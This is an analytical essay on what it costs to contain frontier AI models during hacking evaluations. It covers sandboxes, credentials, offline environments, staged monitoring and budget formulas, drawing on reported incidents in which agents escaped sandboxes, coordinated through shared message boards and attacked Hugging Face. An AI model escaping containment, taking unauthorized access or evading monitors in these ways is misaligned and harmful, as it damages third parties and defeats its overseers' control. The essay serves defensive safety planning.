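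Lost customers are equally hard to count. The latest revenue figures end in June, before the public knew about the break-in. Later figures may show slower growth at OpenAI, but Anthropic was already growing faster, and some customers would have switched anyway. Anthropic also had incidents of its own, so customers worried about containment had no obvious lab to switch to.

Stricter regulation could affect every lab, including those with no known failures. Australia's rapid review is examining whether AI companies should have to report such incidents and whether existing laws are adequate. Information Age says the Medicare breach gives the government more reason to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. Complying with a new law would cost money, but the law might also prevent some harm, and Australia might have passed one without the breach. Only the extra cost of rules that the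 failures caused or hastened should count as a cost of the failures.

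## What does stronger containment cost, and what does it prevent?

Monitoring is the only one of OpenAI's new containment measures with a published cost figure, an overhead of roughly 20%. OpenAI acknowledged that its other measures were also very costly but gave no figures, so outsiders have to estimate the costs from rough assumptions about hardware and engineers' time. Most of the evidence on whether controls work comes from July, when some of OpenAI's barriers held and others failed.

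### Stronger sandboxes

Ordinary containers share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw there can expose the whole machine. The Stack describes two stronger designs. gVisor, an open-source tool from Google, intercepts many of a program's requests before they reach the host's kernel. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that uses hardware features to stay separate from the host. OpenAI began requiring microVMs in the affected environment on July 20.

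Stronger sandboxes cost little to run because they use ordinary processors. Suppose a test run lasts 20 hours and needs 10 hours on a specialized AI chip. At $3 an hour, the chip costs $30. A sandbox at ten cents an hour costs $2, so doubling its price would add less than 7% to the total. Moving existing work into new sandboxes is more expensive. OpenAI checked its research workloads one by one before restarting them, and many were still on hold in mid-August.

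A better sandbox alone would probably not have protected Hugging Face. On July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there. According to OpenAI, the company's network controls blocked that attempt, and the agent got out only by exploiting the package mirror. Virtual machines can fail too. In October, OpenAI had its strongest models attack its rebuilt environment, and it says their findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines.

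### Separate credentials and services

A lab can give each run its own credential, which expires when the run ends and lets the agent download packages but not upload anything. Agents then can't leave files for each other, and staff can trace every request to a run. The lab can also give each run its own mirror, or install the necessary packages in advance and remove the mirror.

Separate credentials would have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to set up their first message board. They would also have hindered the agents in June, when a flaw in the mirror let them turn the shared credential into administrator access. But separate credentials would not have blocked requests that needed no password. Three days after OpenAI withdrew the shared credential as its first repair, agents used such requests to build a new message board out of folder names. OpenAI eventually removed the mirror from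 the environment.

Most of the cost is engineering. If two engineers spent two months on the change, at $25,000 a month each, it would cost $100,000. Installing packages in advance also means that a model can't fetch a package that evaluators didn't expect it to need. Evaluators can reduce this problem by checking which packages earlier models requested for the same tasks.

### Offline environments with stored web pages

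An offline environment replaces the internet with stored copies of the pages and packages that a model might need. In OpenAI's new design, high-risk workloads can use only a cached service, and technical controls stop them from reaching the internet directly or through another service. Independent firewalls enforce the same limits, and workloads can't change their own network rules. The last restriction matters because in July agents created gateways that may have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to internet traffic.

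Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, reports that outside experts think a fully offline environment may be essential for the models with the strongest hacking skills. Working offline would also have prevented more of the known failures than any other single control. The break-ins during Irregular's tests and the unsanctioned actions at AISI all needed a live connection. But an environment is offline only if every service inside it is offline too, and OpenAI's mirror was not.

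Storing 100 terabytes of pages at $20 per terabyte a month would cost $2,000 a month. The labor to choose the pages, test them and keep them current would cost more. Five engineers working for three months would cost $375,000 at the same rate as before. A model may also do worse without a live connection, which could cost the lab more than the engineering.

### How staged monitoring works

Having a large AI model read everything another model does could cost about as much as running the model being monitored. OpenAI's staged system reduces this cost by using detectors to select the cases that more expensive automated investigators read. The investigators check the monitored model's tool use, written reasoning and the whole sequence of events for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards.

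If the detectors cost a share c of the monitored computing power, a full investigation costs a share r, and the detectors pass on a share p of the activity, the overhead is:

Overhead = c + p·r

Suppose the detectors cost 2% as much as the run and a full investigation costs as much as the run, so r is 100%. An overhead of 20% then means that the detectors flag 18% of the activity for investigation. Lowering their sensitivity so that they flag half as much would cut the overhead to 11%, but the investigators would see fewer real incidents.

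Tests of hacking ability may cost more than average to monitor, because detectors will flag more of the model's legitimate activity. OpenAI noted that the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

Monitors that read a model's internal activity also need access to its inner workings. A contractor such as Irregular would normally use the model through the lab's servers, so the lab would have to run these monitors itself, even when the contractor runs the test.

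### The 20% in dollars

ExploitGym gives a realistic size for an evaluation campaign. Suppose a lab tries each of its 898 tasks 50 times, and each run takes 10 chip-hours at $3:

Running the models: 898 × 50 × 10 × $3 = $1,347,000

Monitoring them: 20% × $1,347,000 = $269,400

The cost of monitoring depends heavily on how long the models work. It would be about $27,000 at 1 chip-hour per run and $2.7 million at 100 chip-hours.

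Even the highest figure is small compared with the damage. OpenAI's search through its old records costs more than $500,000 a day, so monitoring the middle version of this campaign would cost about as much as half a day of that search. If the July incident cost OpenAI $44 million, which is the low estimate, the monitoring would pay for itself by lowering the chance of such an incident by 0.6 percentage points.

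The same figures allow a rough estimate of τ, the control cost scale. Monitoring twenty such campaigns a year would cost $5.4 million. If monitoring halved the expected loss, τ would be about $7.8 million. If it prevented only a tenth of the loss, τ would be about $51 million. We therefore know the price of monitoring much better than its value for money, which depends on how often it works.

Staff have to answer the alerts as well. If one run in 1,000 sets off a severe alert, the campaign's 44,900 runs will produce about 45 of them. Three people spending half an hour on each, at $150 an hour per person, would cost about $10,000. If one run in 50 set off an alert, a ten-day campaign would produce one every 16 minutes. The labor would cost only about $200,000, but no team could investigate the alerts properly at that pace.

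OpenAI also monitors reinforcement learning, at a much higher cost. With an overhead of about 20%, a lab that used $1 billion of computing power a year on the monitored work would pay about $200 million more for monitoring, though only the part for evaluations belongs in the evaluation budget. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring.

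### Would monitoring have caught the July incident?

OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. If so, the alert would have come by about the time an agent found the 14 working credentials, and staff could have stopped the test before anyone used them against Hugging Face's servers.

This is weaker evidence than a live test. OpenAI knew what had happened, and while investigating the incident it had made its review tools better at spotting this kind of behavior. A monitor would not have these advantages against a new kind of attack. A monitor that raised constant false alarms would also have caught the incident, so a lab needs to know how often the monitor it tested interrupts harmless runs.

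In another test, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations from internal use in which a model had previously misbehaved. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those it missed to be low severity. In one missed case, a model explored other machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. That may be minor in everyday office use, but similar exploring during a hacking test can be an early sign of an escape. In October, METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that it found gaps in the monitoring OpenAI used in July.

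A lab can't rely only on barriers. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said the July incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

### Deciding to stop, and stopping

If monitors catch 90% of escapes in time but staff stop the run in only half of those cases, the lab prevents 45% of escapes. With a rule that gets staff to stop the run in 90% of those cases, the lab would prevent 81%. Perfect monitors without such a rule would prevent only 50%.

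OpenAI's 30-minute rule is meant to achieve this by making a pause the default after a severe alert. Under that rule, the on-call staff in June would have had to show that the scanning was harmless. OpenAI is also building a system that ends a test if nobody answers the page. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Such documents take more staff time than a rule about alerts, but writing them requires people to decide in advance what would justify stopping.

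Pausing an evaluation is cheap. If the $1.35 million campaign runs for ten days, a half-hour pause leaves about $2,800 of computing power idle. The same pause in a training run on 70,000 chips would waste about $105,000. A lab can therefore afford to pause evaluations on much weaker evidence than it would want before pausing its largest training runs.

Automatic shutdown removes the delay for clear violations, such as an internet connection from an offline test, but a person still has to review vaguer signals. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system finding something suspicious, and staff then have another 30 minutes to respond, so the full process can take an hour. On July 19, the staff response alone took about five and a half hours.

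A lab also has to know where a model is running. OpenAI believed it had shut down every workload using the research model's family by July 23, but later found another version and stopped it on July 29. Finding versions that an earlier shutdown missed is one reason to have a central system like Control Room, even if staff rarely need it to stop anything within seconds.

### Attacks by the lab's own models

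Barriers that work now may have gaps within months because engineers keep changing the systems around them. OpenAI therefore plans to have its own models attack its research environments continuously, so that staff can repair flaws before a model under test finds them. The October exercise revealed new paths to the internet and ways for agents to communicate across isolated tasks. OpenAI said these attacks use a lot of computing power. At $30 per run, 5,000 attacks would cost $150,000, excluding repairs.

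Some risk would remain even if all 5,000 attacks failed. When an event doesn't occur in n independent attempts, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the chance of success per attack could still be as high as 0.06%. At that rate, a campaign of 44,900 runs could produce about 27 escapes if every agent tried as hard as the attackers did. Most agents wouldn't try that hard, but a new model may be more skilled than the models that tested its environment.

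Two cheaper versions of the same idea also help, and OpenAI is adding both. Automated probes can check every hour whether a test machine can open a website, which would have revealed Irregular's connection. Tripwires are planted files or passwords that no legitimate task requires, so staff know something is wrong when an agent uses one.

### Making models less likely to attack

Besides using barriers and alarms, a lab can try to reduce the number of agents that look for a way out. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents.

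The main evidence for this approach is the drop of more than a hundredfold that OpenAI found in preliminary experiments with its production instructions and software. OpenAI compared these with the short, general instructions it normally uses to test research models.

This is a very large effect for a measure that costs almost nothing, but it might not have been enough. A hundredth of the roughly 700 attackers in METR's estimate is seven, and a single agent found the 14 credentials. But seven attackers might have achieved much less than 700, since they depended on each other's discoveries. OpenAI designed and ran these experiments itself, after it knew which behavior it wanted to prevent.

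OpenAI's products also have an automatic reviewer, a second model that checks certain risky actions before they happen. In preliminary tests on runs from the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. A reviewer that can block an action gives more protection than an alert sent afterward. For a hacking test, evaluators would have to specify which systems the agent may attack, or the reviewer would block the work they want to measure.

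### What a safer test may miss

Safeguards and offline environments can make a model look less capable than it is. On July 19, OpenAI's agents downloaded an attack program for a recently published Linux flaw and adapted it to the machine they were on. A human attacker would do the same, but a model working offline from web pages saved before the flaw was published could not have downloaded the program. In July the agents also combined leaked passwords, new flaws and several companies' services, and an evaluation made up of separate tasks would have shown little of that ability.

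Underrating a dangerous model can cost more than a containment breach. Suppose an offline environment cuts the chance of a $100 million breach from 10% to 2%, saving $8 million in expected loss. Suppose it also raises the chance that the lab underrates a dangerous model by two percentage points, and that releasing such a model with too little protection would do $1 billion of damage. This adds $20 million in expected loss, more than the $8 million saved, so the offline environment is worse overall. If the chance rose by only half a point, the added loss would be $5 million and the offline environment would be worthwhile.

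People who want fewer live tests reply that labs can run realistic tests on simulated networks. A lab can fill such a network with fictional companies, copies of real software, planted passwords and recent security bulletins, then let the model attack all of it. Another AI model can play a person whom an attacker might try to deceive, such as the project maintainer whom an agent pressed at AISI. This answers most of the objection for tests of breaking into networks, but it is less convincing for skills that depend on the size and disorder of the real internet, which a lab can't fully copy.

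A lab can partly measure what it loses by testing offline. It could run an older, weaker model both offline and online and compare the scores, although the gap may be larger for a stronger model that makes better use of the internet. A lab can also act on incomplete results by assuming the worst. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold, according to Constantin, and it tightened monitoring before it was sure. If the model turns out to be harmless, much of what the lab loses by being cautious is time.

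Labs could still justify keeping some tests with fewer restrictions, but they don't need to run all 898 tasks this way. A random 200 would give the success rate to within about seven percentage points and require 78% fewer runs, giving the model fewer chances to escape. A random sample could miss rare successes, though. If only five tasks would reveal a new skill, there is a 28% chance that the sample includes none of them, so evaluators should choose the most informative tasks instead.

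Whether to keep the 198 unsolved tasks is the hardest decision. Agents working on them were the most likely to look for a way out, but solving one would be the clearest sign of a new ability. A reasonable compromise is to keep the tasks that someone has shown to be solvable and drop the rest.

AISI made similar changes before resuming most of its evaluations. It reconsidered their design and the environments they run in, and began monitoring them in real time. This took about two months, so a lab that waits for an incident before making such changes may have to do without its riskiest tests for that long.

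### Which controls to buy first

The order below reflects likely benefit per dollar for a lab starting with weak containment. The figures are the illustrative ones from above, except for the 20% overhead.

| Order | Control | Main cost | Where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear rules on who stops a run | Staff time | OpenAI's June alert |
| 2 | Automatic shutdown | $2,800 for each half-hour false alarm | Irregular's accidental connection |
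| 3 | Separate credentials and services | $100,000 | OpenAI's message board and mirror |
| 4 | Offline environment | $375,000, plus some realism | Irregular and AISI |
| 5 | Monitoring of reasoning and actions | 20% of computing power, or $270,000 per campaign | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 6 | Stronger sandboxes | Moving existing tests | Some of the later steps at OpenAI |
| 7 | Continuous testing by AI attackers | $150,000 per round, plus repairs | Unknown flaws in the mirror |

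Rules rank first because they cost almost nothing, although they depend on alarms. Automatic shutdown ranks second for tests that should be offline, where a simple connection check can trigger it. For tests with legitimate internet access, shutdown depends on the monitors, so it ranks alongside them.

Monitoring ranks below the offline environment because the lab has to pay for it in every campaign. But it may deserve a larger share of the budget than any control ranked above it, since the cheaper controls mostly prevent known mistakes. Stronger sandboxes rank low because an agent that left its sandbox in July still needed a separate way onto the internet. Testing by AI attackers ranks last because it finds weaknesses in the other controls, and a lab without those controls already knows what it needs to fix.

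## How should spending grow as models become more capable?

A containment budget can become outdated as soon as a lab has a stronger model to test. In April 2026, the best model AISI had tested for hacking ability could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two models it tested could reliably take over a network with much better security.

### AISI's results in April and December

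The April test used The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It finished an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. According to The Decoder, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts.

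That network had no staff defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI then built harder networks, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models performed on it.

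| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on this network, which implies, with 95% confidence, that its true success rate there is at least 78%. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

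The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their hacking safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A lab that monitors its tests would have had more than five hours to notice even the fastest attack, and OpenAI's process for raising and answering an alert should take about one hour. But the models had no monitor to evade, so the test doesn't show whether one would have noticed them.

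A jump from no successes to success in every run also makes the change in skill look more sudden than it was. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates on FrontierCyber, a set of tasks using real software and hardware. They rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy tasks and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult tasks. Attacks on networks magnify such gains because they require many steps in a row. A model that completes each of 32 independent steps 90% of the time finishes the whole attack in 3% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it finishes in 72%. A lab should therefore not assume that its next model will fail at an attack just because the current one always does.

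### Likelier escapes, greater damage and weaker controls

Capability can affect each of the three quantities in the budget formula, z∗ = τ·ln(vL/τ).

The probability of a breach, v, depends on how often models try to escape and how often they succeed. More skilled models succeed more often, but v can't exceed 100%, which limits how much a rise in v can add to the budget. If a breach went from a 50% chance to a certainty, the lab in the earlier worked example would add only $7 million to its budget.

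The damage, L, has no such limit. A model that can break into well-defended networks has more possible victims than one limited to weakly defended ones, and it can attack more of them before anyone stops it. The price of computing power is unlikely to limit the number of attacks much. At $168 per attack, the $1.35 million of computing power in a large ExploitGym campaign would pay for about 8,000 attacks like those on Zero Energy. We can still only guess how much harm such a model would do outside a test, because Astra wasn't involved in the break-in at Hugging Face.

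Stronger models can also make controls less effective, which raises the control cost scale, τ. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that monitors are substantially less able to follow the model's written reasoning. If monitoring that used to prevent half of the expected loss prevented only an eighth, its τ would rise from $7.8 million to about $40 million, and the same protection would cost about five times as much.

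Some controls should remain effective longer than others as models become more capable. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning depends on what the model writes, but removing a network connection works against any model that needs the network to get out. Basic precautions also remain worthwhile, because in most of the summer's test incidents, models got into real systems by simple means such as reusing exposed credentials (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A lab preparing for stronger models should spend more of its budget on controls that don't depend on the model being unskilled or its reasoning being easy to read.

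### The budget in five cases

The first row of the table has an expected loss of $100 million and a τ of $10 million. The other rows show a tenfold higher expected loss under different assumptions about τ. All figures are in millions of dollars a year.

| Case | Expected loss (vL) | τ | Best budget (z∗) | Loss that remains | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 23 | 10 | 33 |
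| Only the loss grows tenfold | 1,000 | 10 | 46 | 10 | 56 |
| Loss grows tenfold, τ fivefold | 1,000 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Both grow tenfold | 1,000 | 100 | 230 | 100 | 330 |
| τ reaches the expected loss | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A tenfold increase in the expected loss only doubles the budget if the controls work as well as before. The increase is much larger when the controls also become less effective. If the expected loss grows by a factor a and τ grows by a factor b, the new budget is:

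New z∗ = bτ·[ln(vL/τ) + ln(a/b)]

Here vL and τ are the values before the change. Growth in τ multiplies everything in the brackets, while growth in the loss only adds a logarithm. When the loss and τ grow by the same factor, ln(a/b) is zero and the budget grows by that factor.

As with smaller losses, the budget rises with τ to a peak, here $368 million, and then falls. The total cost rises throughout, so a falling budget in this range doesn't mean the lab has become safer.

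To know how fast its budget should grow, a lab therefore needs to measure τ for each new model. It could do this by letting the model attack a copy of the test environment with and then without a particular control. If the control stopped half of the previous model's escapes but stops only an eighth of the new model's, knowing this would help the lab set its budget more than a more precise estimate of the damage would.

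### When spending on containment no longer pays

The formula recommends spending nothing in two opposite situations. If the expected loss is $5 million and τ is $10 million, the test is too harmless to justify further protection. If both are $1 billion, the test is extremely dangerous, but the first dollar of containment would prevent only a dollar of loss, and each later dollar would prevent less.

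In the dangerous case, a lab that follows the formula and still runs the test accepts an expected loss of $1 billion. Its real choice is between changing the test and cancelling it, and it has to know what the test is worth to decide.

At the best budget, the lab pays z∗ for containment and still has an expected loss of τ. Adding the two gives the full cost of the risk:

Total cost = τ·ln(vL/τ) + τ = τ(1 + ln(vL/τ))

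The lab should run the tests only if what they reveal is worth more than this amount plus the ordinary cost of running them. The tests must be worth at least $33 million at the starting point, and at least $330 million once both the loss and τ have grown tenfold. If τ is greater than the expected loss, the lab buys no extra containment and the threshold is vL.

### What the result of a test is worth

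A test result is valuable if it changes what the lab does. For example, a lab might think there is a 30% chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model with ordinary protection would cause $1 billion of damage, which extra precautions costing $150 million would prevent. Without a test, the lab should take the precautions, because the expected damage of $300 million is greater than their cost. A perfect test would let it skip them in the 70% of cases where the model is harmless, saving an average of $105 million.

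This test is worth running at the starting point, where the risk costs $33 million, and in the case where only the loss has grown tenfold, which raises the cost of the risk to $56 million. It isn't worth running in the cases where the risk costs $200 million and $330 million.

The result may even become less valuable as models improve. If a dangerous model could cause $10 billion of damage instead of $1 billion, the perfect test would still save only $105 million, because the lab would take the precautions even without the test. If the lab were already 90% sure the model was dangerous, the test would save only $15 million.

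But besides showing whether a model is dangerous, tests can show which kinds of attack it is good at, which helps the lab design its safeguards and helps outsiders prepare. Precautions also become more expensive if they delay a more profitable model. Both effects raise the value of testing, so a lab shouldn't assume it can stop testing its strongest models. It should drop only the tests whose results wouldn't change what it does.

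### Changing the test instead

Even a test that passes this condition may not be the best one. If a live test costs $56 million in risk and yields information worth $60 million, its net benefit is $4 million. An offline version that yields information worth only $45 million but costs $10 million has a net benefit of $35 million, so the lab should choose the offline version.

Labs can also reduce the risk by running fewer tasks. Running 200 ExploitGym tasks instead of 898 cuts an expected loss of $1 billion to about $220 million, if every run carries the same risk. Once further controls would cost more than the losses they prevent, running fewer tasks may be the only cheap way to lower the expected loss.

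Shorter runs also help, but they can understate what a model can do. A five-hour limit would have ended all 12 of AISI's runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy before they succeeded. In April, AISI found that models kept making progress up to its limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. A lab could start with short runs and extend them only for tasks on which the model is making progress, so that fewer agents spend many hours looking for a way out.

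### What could slow the growth

The budget would grow slowly if AI improved defense as much as it improves attacks. The expected loss could then rise tenfold while τ stayed at $10 million, and the lab would need $46 million instead of $230 million. Some evidence suggests that AI is improving defenses. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has said AI is helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Linux kernel maintainers alone fixed more than a thousand in one month, according to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

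Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks attackers have the advantage for now because they can use AI more freely than defenders can. This is probably less of a problem for a test environment than for a hospital or a bank. If an AI defender accidentally shuts down a test network, the lab loses some research time, but no patients or customers suffer. The lab can also give the defender its source code and network plans. But it must often use an older model to defend against a new one, since nobody has yet tested the new model well enough to trust it with the job.

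Fixed costs grow more slowly than risk if a lab spreads them over many tests. A separate network that costs $30 million, lasts three years and serves 20 campaigns a year costs $500,000 per campaign. If stronger models make it obsolete after one year, that triples to $1.5 million. AISI had expected Zero Energy to challenge models for much longer than it did, and barriers around a test could become outdated just as quickly.

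Better-aligned models would make fewer attempts to escape. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding simulated systems. Sol tried to get into those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried and still solved some tasks legitimately. If better alignment reduced the chance of a breach by 90%, it would cancel out a tenfold increase in damage and leave the budget at $23 million.

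Setting a budget based on that result alone would be risky. Zero attempts in 100 tests, for example, would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 3%, or about 1,350 attempts in a campaign of 44,900 runs. OpenAI also designed the test around an incident it already understood. The versions that labs test earlier in development may not behave as well as the finished model. On September 20, after OpenAI published the result, one of its models escaped from a restricted training environment.

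Finally, an escaped model may do less additional harm if criminals already have something similar. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the leading models in hacking skill. AISI found that this gap had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured in 2025, but warned that open-weight models might not match the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and linked this partly to cheap, capable open models (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

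As such attacks become common, potential victims have more reason to repair the flaws that an escaped model would use. But these repairs mainly lower the risk of testing older models, because a lab's newest model is usually more capable than any model the public can download. They also don't lower the lab's own costs after an escape, which made up most of the measurable cost of OpenAI's failures.

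### What could speed it up

Models that adapt to defenses can make partial protection nearly worthless. Suppose an environment has ten ways out, and closing each one costs $5 million. Closing five halves the risk from an agent that tries one way at random and gives up if it fails, but closing nine does nothing against an agent that keeps trying until one works. Against the second agent, with an expected loss of $100 million, the lab should either spend $50 million to close all ten or spend nothing. If the next model can find 30 ways out, closing them would cost $150 million, more than the expected loss, and the lab would do better to change the test.

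OpenAI had a similar problem in July, when agents kept finding new flaws after it fixed the known ones. Real environments are less extreme than the example, because finding another way out takes time and gives monitors more to detect. Still, a lab can't assume that fixing half of the known flaws halves the risk.

Agents can become far more likely to escape by sharing their discoveries, even if none of them becomes more skilled. If an escape requires three separate discoveries, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of making each one, a single agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three. Among 1,200 agents working alone, the chance that any of them escapes is about 0.12%. If they can leave each other notes, the group needs to make each discovery only once, and escape is almost certain. Even with only 100 agents, sharing raises the chance from 0.01% to about 25%.

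Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board at OpenAI, though the discoveries they needed were certainly not this simple. Separate credentials and services cost little compared with monitoring, and they become more valuable as more agents take part in a test. A lab that plans to run more agents at once should buy this separation first, even if the model hasn't changed.

Extreme losses affect a risk-neutral lab's budget less than one might expect. In the earlier illustration, raising the largest possible loss tenfold adds only about $7 million to the budget if τ is $10 million. If greater capability also lowered the tail index from 0.7 to 0.5, the mean loss per breach, with losses capped at $10 billion, would rise from $7.1 million to about $32 million, adding another $15 million to the budget. The effect is much stronger for a lab that a single loss could bankrupt. Such a lab may need to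 rule out certain tests even when the average result looks acceptable.

### Capability tiers

In practice, labs tie their safeguards to capability tiers rather than to a formula. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity and Sol one tier lower, at High. A model can be rated Critical if it has the skill at exploiting unknown flaws that OpenAI found in Astra, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. According to Constantin, AISI considers its results on Zero Energy consistent with a Critical rating for both Astra models.

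A Critical rating, unlike a High rating, requires safeguards during development, including during testing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI also paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, and promised to recommend security controls to outside testers for their riskier evaluations. These recommendations matter because an outside tester's environment may be less secure than the lab's own.

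However, none of the models that attacked Hugging Face had a Critical rating. OpenAI's policy required extra protection during development only for models with that rating, but less capable models managed a serious escape. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring rules to tests of other strong models.

A tier also describes only the model, while the formula includes the test too. Even a Critical model poses little risk when answering written questions on a machine with no tools, but a weaker model can do real damage if it has a live connection and its refusals are switched off. Assigning a tier to each combination of model and test would be better.

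Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic withdrew this commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. The commitment covered much the same situation as when τ has reached the expected loss and more spending doesn't help.

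Anthropic's argument about competition is weaker for a single test than for training as a whole. A lab can cancel one dangerous evaluation, treat the model as if it had shown the ability being tested, and continue its other work. It would lose some information and perhaps some sales, but it wouldn't have to leave developing stronger models to competitors.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also uses thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. In the 2025 version, the security levels attached to these thresholds were meant to prevent the theft of model weights, so meeting them wouldn't necessarily stop a model from escaping its test environment.

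### Steps or a smooth curve

Raising the budget in tiers has practical advantages over raising it a little with each improvement in a model. Many controls only work once they are complete, and staff or outside reviewers can check a list of required controls more easily than an estimate of τ. A lab that has committed to a list in advance will also find it harder to argue for an exception when a release is late.

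The main disadvantage is that the lab spends too little just before each step. In this example, a lab can choose only between a $23 million design and a $230 million design, and capability raises the expected loss and τ by the same factor. When the expected loss and τ have tripled, the ideal budget would be $69 million, with a total cost of $99 million. The total is $162 million with the cheaper design and $230 million with the expensive one, so the lab should wait. When both have grown fivefold, the total is $339 million with the cheaper design and $235 million with the expensive one.

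The two designs cost the same when the expected loss and τ have grown about 3.8-fold, so the lab should switch well before they have grown tenfold, the level at which $230 million would be the ideal budget. A design in between would reduce the waste further.

Tiers also create a timing problem, because a lab assigns a tier after testing a model but needs the containment before the test begins. If it uses the protections for the previous model's tier, it will run the first dangerous test of a new model behind barriers designed for a weaker one. A safer rule is to contain each new model as if it belonged to the tier above the previous model's, then relax the controls if the results allow it. OpenAI took a step toward this in August when it acted on the possibility that Astra was Critical.

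### Before or after an incident

A lab that builds stronger controls early may pay for protection it doesn't need yet, but waiting may force it to run dangerous tests without those controls or stop work until they are ready. OpenAI paused its large reinforcement learning run and restarted it on August 28, once it had put new safety and security requirements in place.

The formula can compare the costs of raising the budget too early and too late. In the table's starting case, the right budget is $23 million a year, and it rises to $150 million after the loss has grown tenfold and τ fivefold. Moving to the larger budget too early wastes about $10 million a month, while moving too late and continuing to test raises the lab's expected total cost by about $38 million a month. With these numbers, the lab should have the stronger controls ready as soon as there is about a one-in-five chance that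 its models have reached the higher level.

Waiting has one advantage, since an incident shows which controls failed. Before July, OpenAI might have spent a large sum on stronger sandboxes and left the package mirror unchanged. But a lab can learn much of this without an incident by having its own models attack the environment or by studying what went wrong at other labs.

Some spending can also wait more safely than the rest. A lab can change its rules on who stops a run within days, and it can add computing power for monitors fairly quickly if it has spare chips. Building a separate network and hiring people who can run it may each take many months, so the lab should start on those first, before it knows exactly how capable its next model will be.

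## Why might a lab left to itself spend too little?

The budget formula gives the best result for everyone only if the lab counts the whole expected loss. A self-interested lab counts only the part it would bear. The rest is an externality, a loss that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Hugging Face, for instance, had no say in how OpenAI ran its hacking tests.

### A lab that bears a quarter of the loss

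Suppose a test environment has an expected loss of $100 million a year and a τ of $10 million, as in the earlier worked example, but the lab bears only $25 million of the loss. If f is the fraction of the loss that the lab bears, and its own expected loss is greater than τ, then:

Lab's budget = τ·ln(f·vL/τ)

Best budget for everyone = τ·ln(vL/τ)

Gap = τ·ln(1/f)

The lab spends $10 million × ln(2.5), or about $9 million. The best amount is $23 million, so the lab underspends by $10 million × ln(4), or about $14 million. It stops when its own remaining expected loss equals τ, which is $10 million. Because the lab bears only a quarter of the total loss, the total expected loss left over is $40 million, compared with $10 million at the best level of spending.

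Even after counting its share of the extra breaches, the lab saves about $6 million by spending less. Outsiders lose $22.5 million.

| Share the lab bears | Lab's budget | Expected loss left | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $23.0 million | $10.0 million | $33.0 million |
| 75% | $20.1 million | $13.3 million | $33.5 million |
| 50% | $16.1 million | $20.0 million | $36.1 million |
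| 25% | $9.2 million | $40.0 million | $49.2 million |
| 10% or less | $0 | $100.0 million | $100.0 million |

A lab that bears three-quarters of the loss spends almost the right amount. The damage from underspending grows quickly as the lab's share falls below half. A lab whose expected loss is below τ spends nothing, because even its first dollar would prevent less than a dollar of its own loss. In this example, that happens when the lab bears less than 10% of the loss.

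The gap also grows as controls become less effective. If stronger models raised τ to $50 million and the expected loss to $1 billion, a lab bearing a quarter of the loss would underspend by $69 million.

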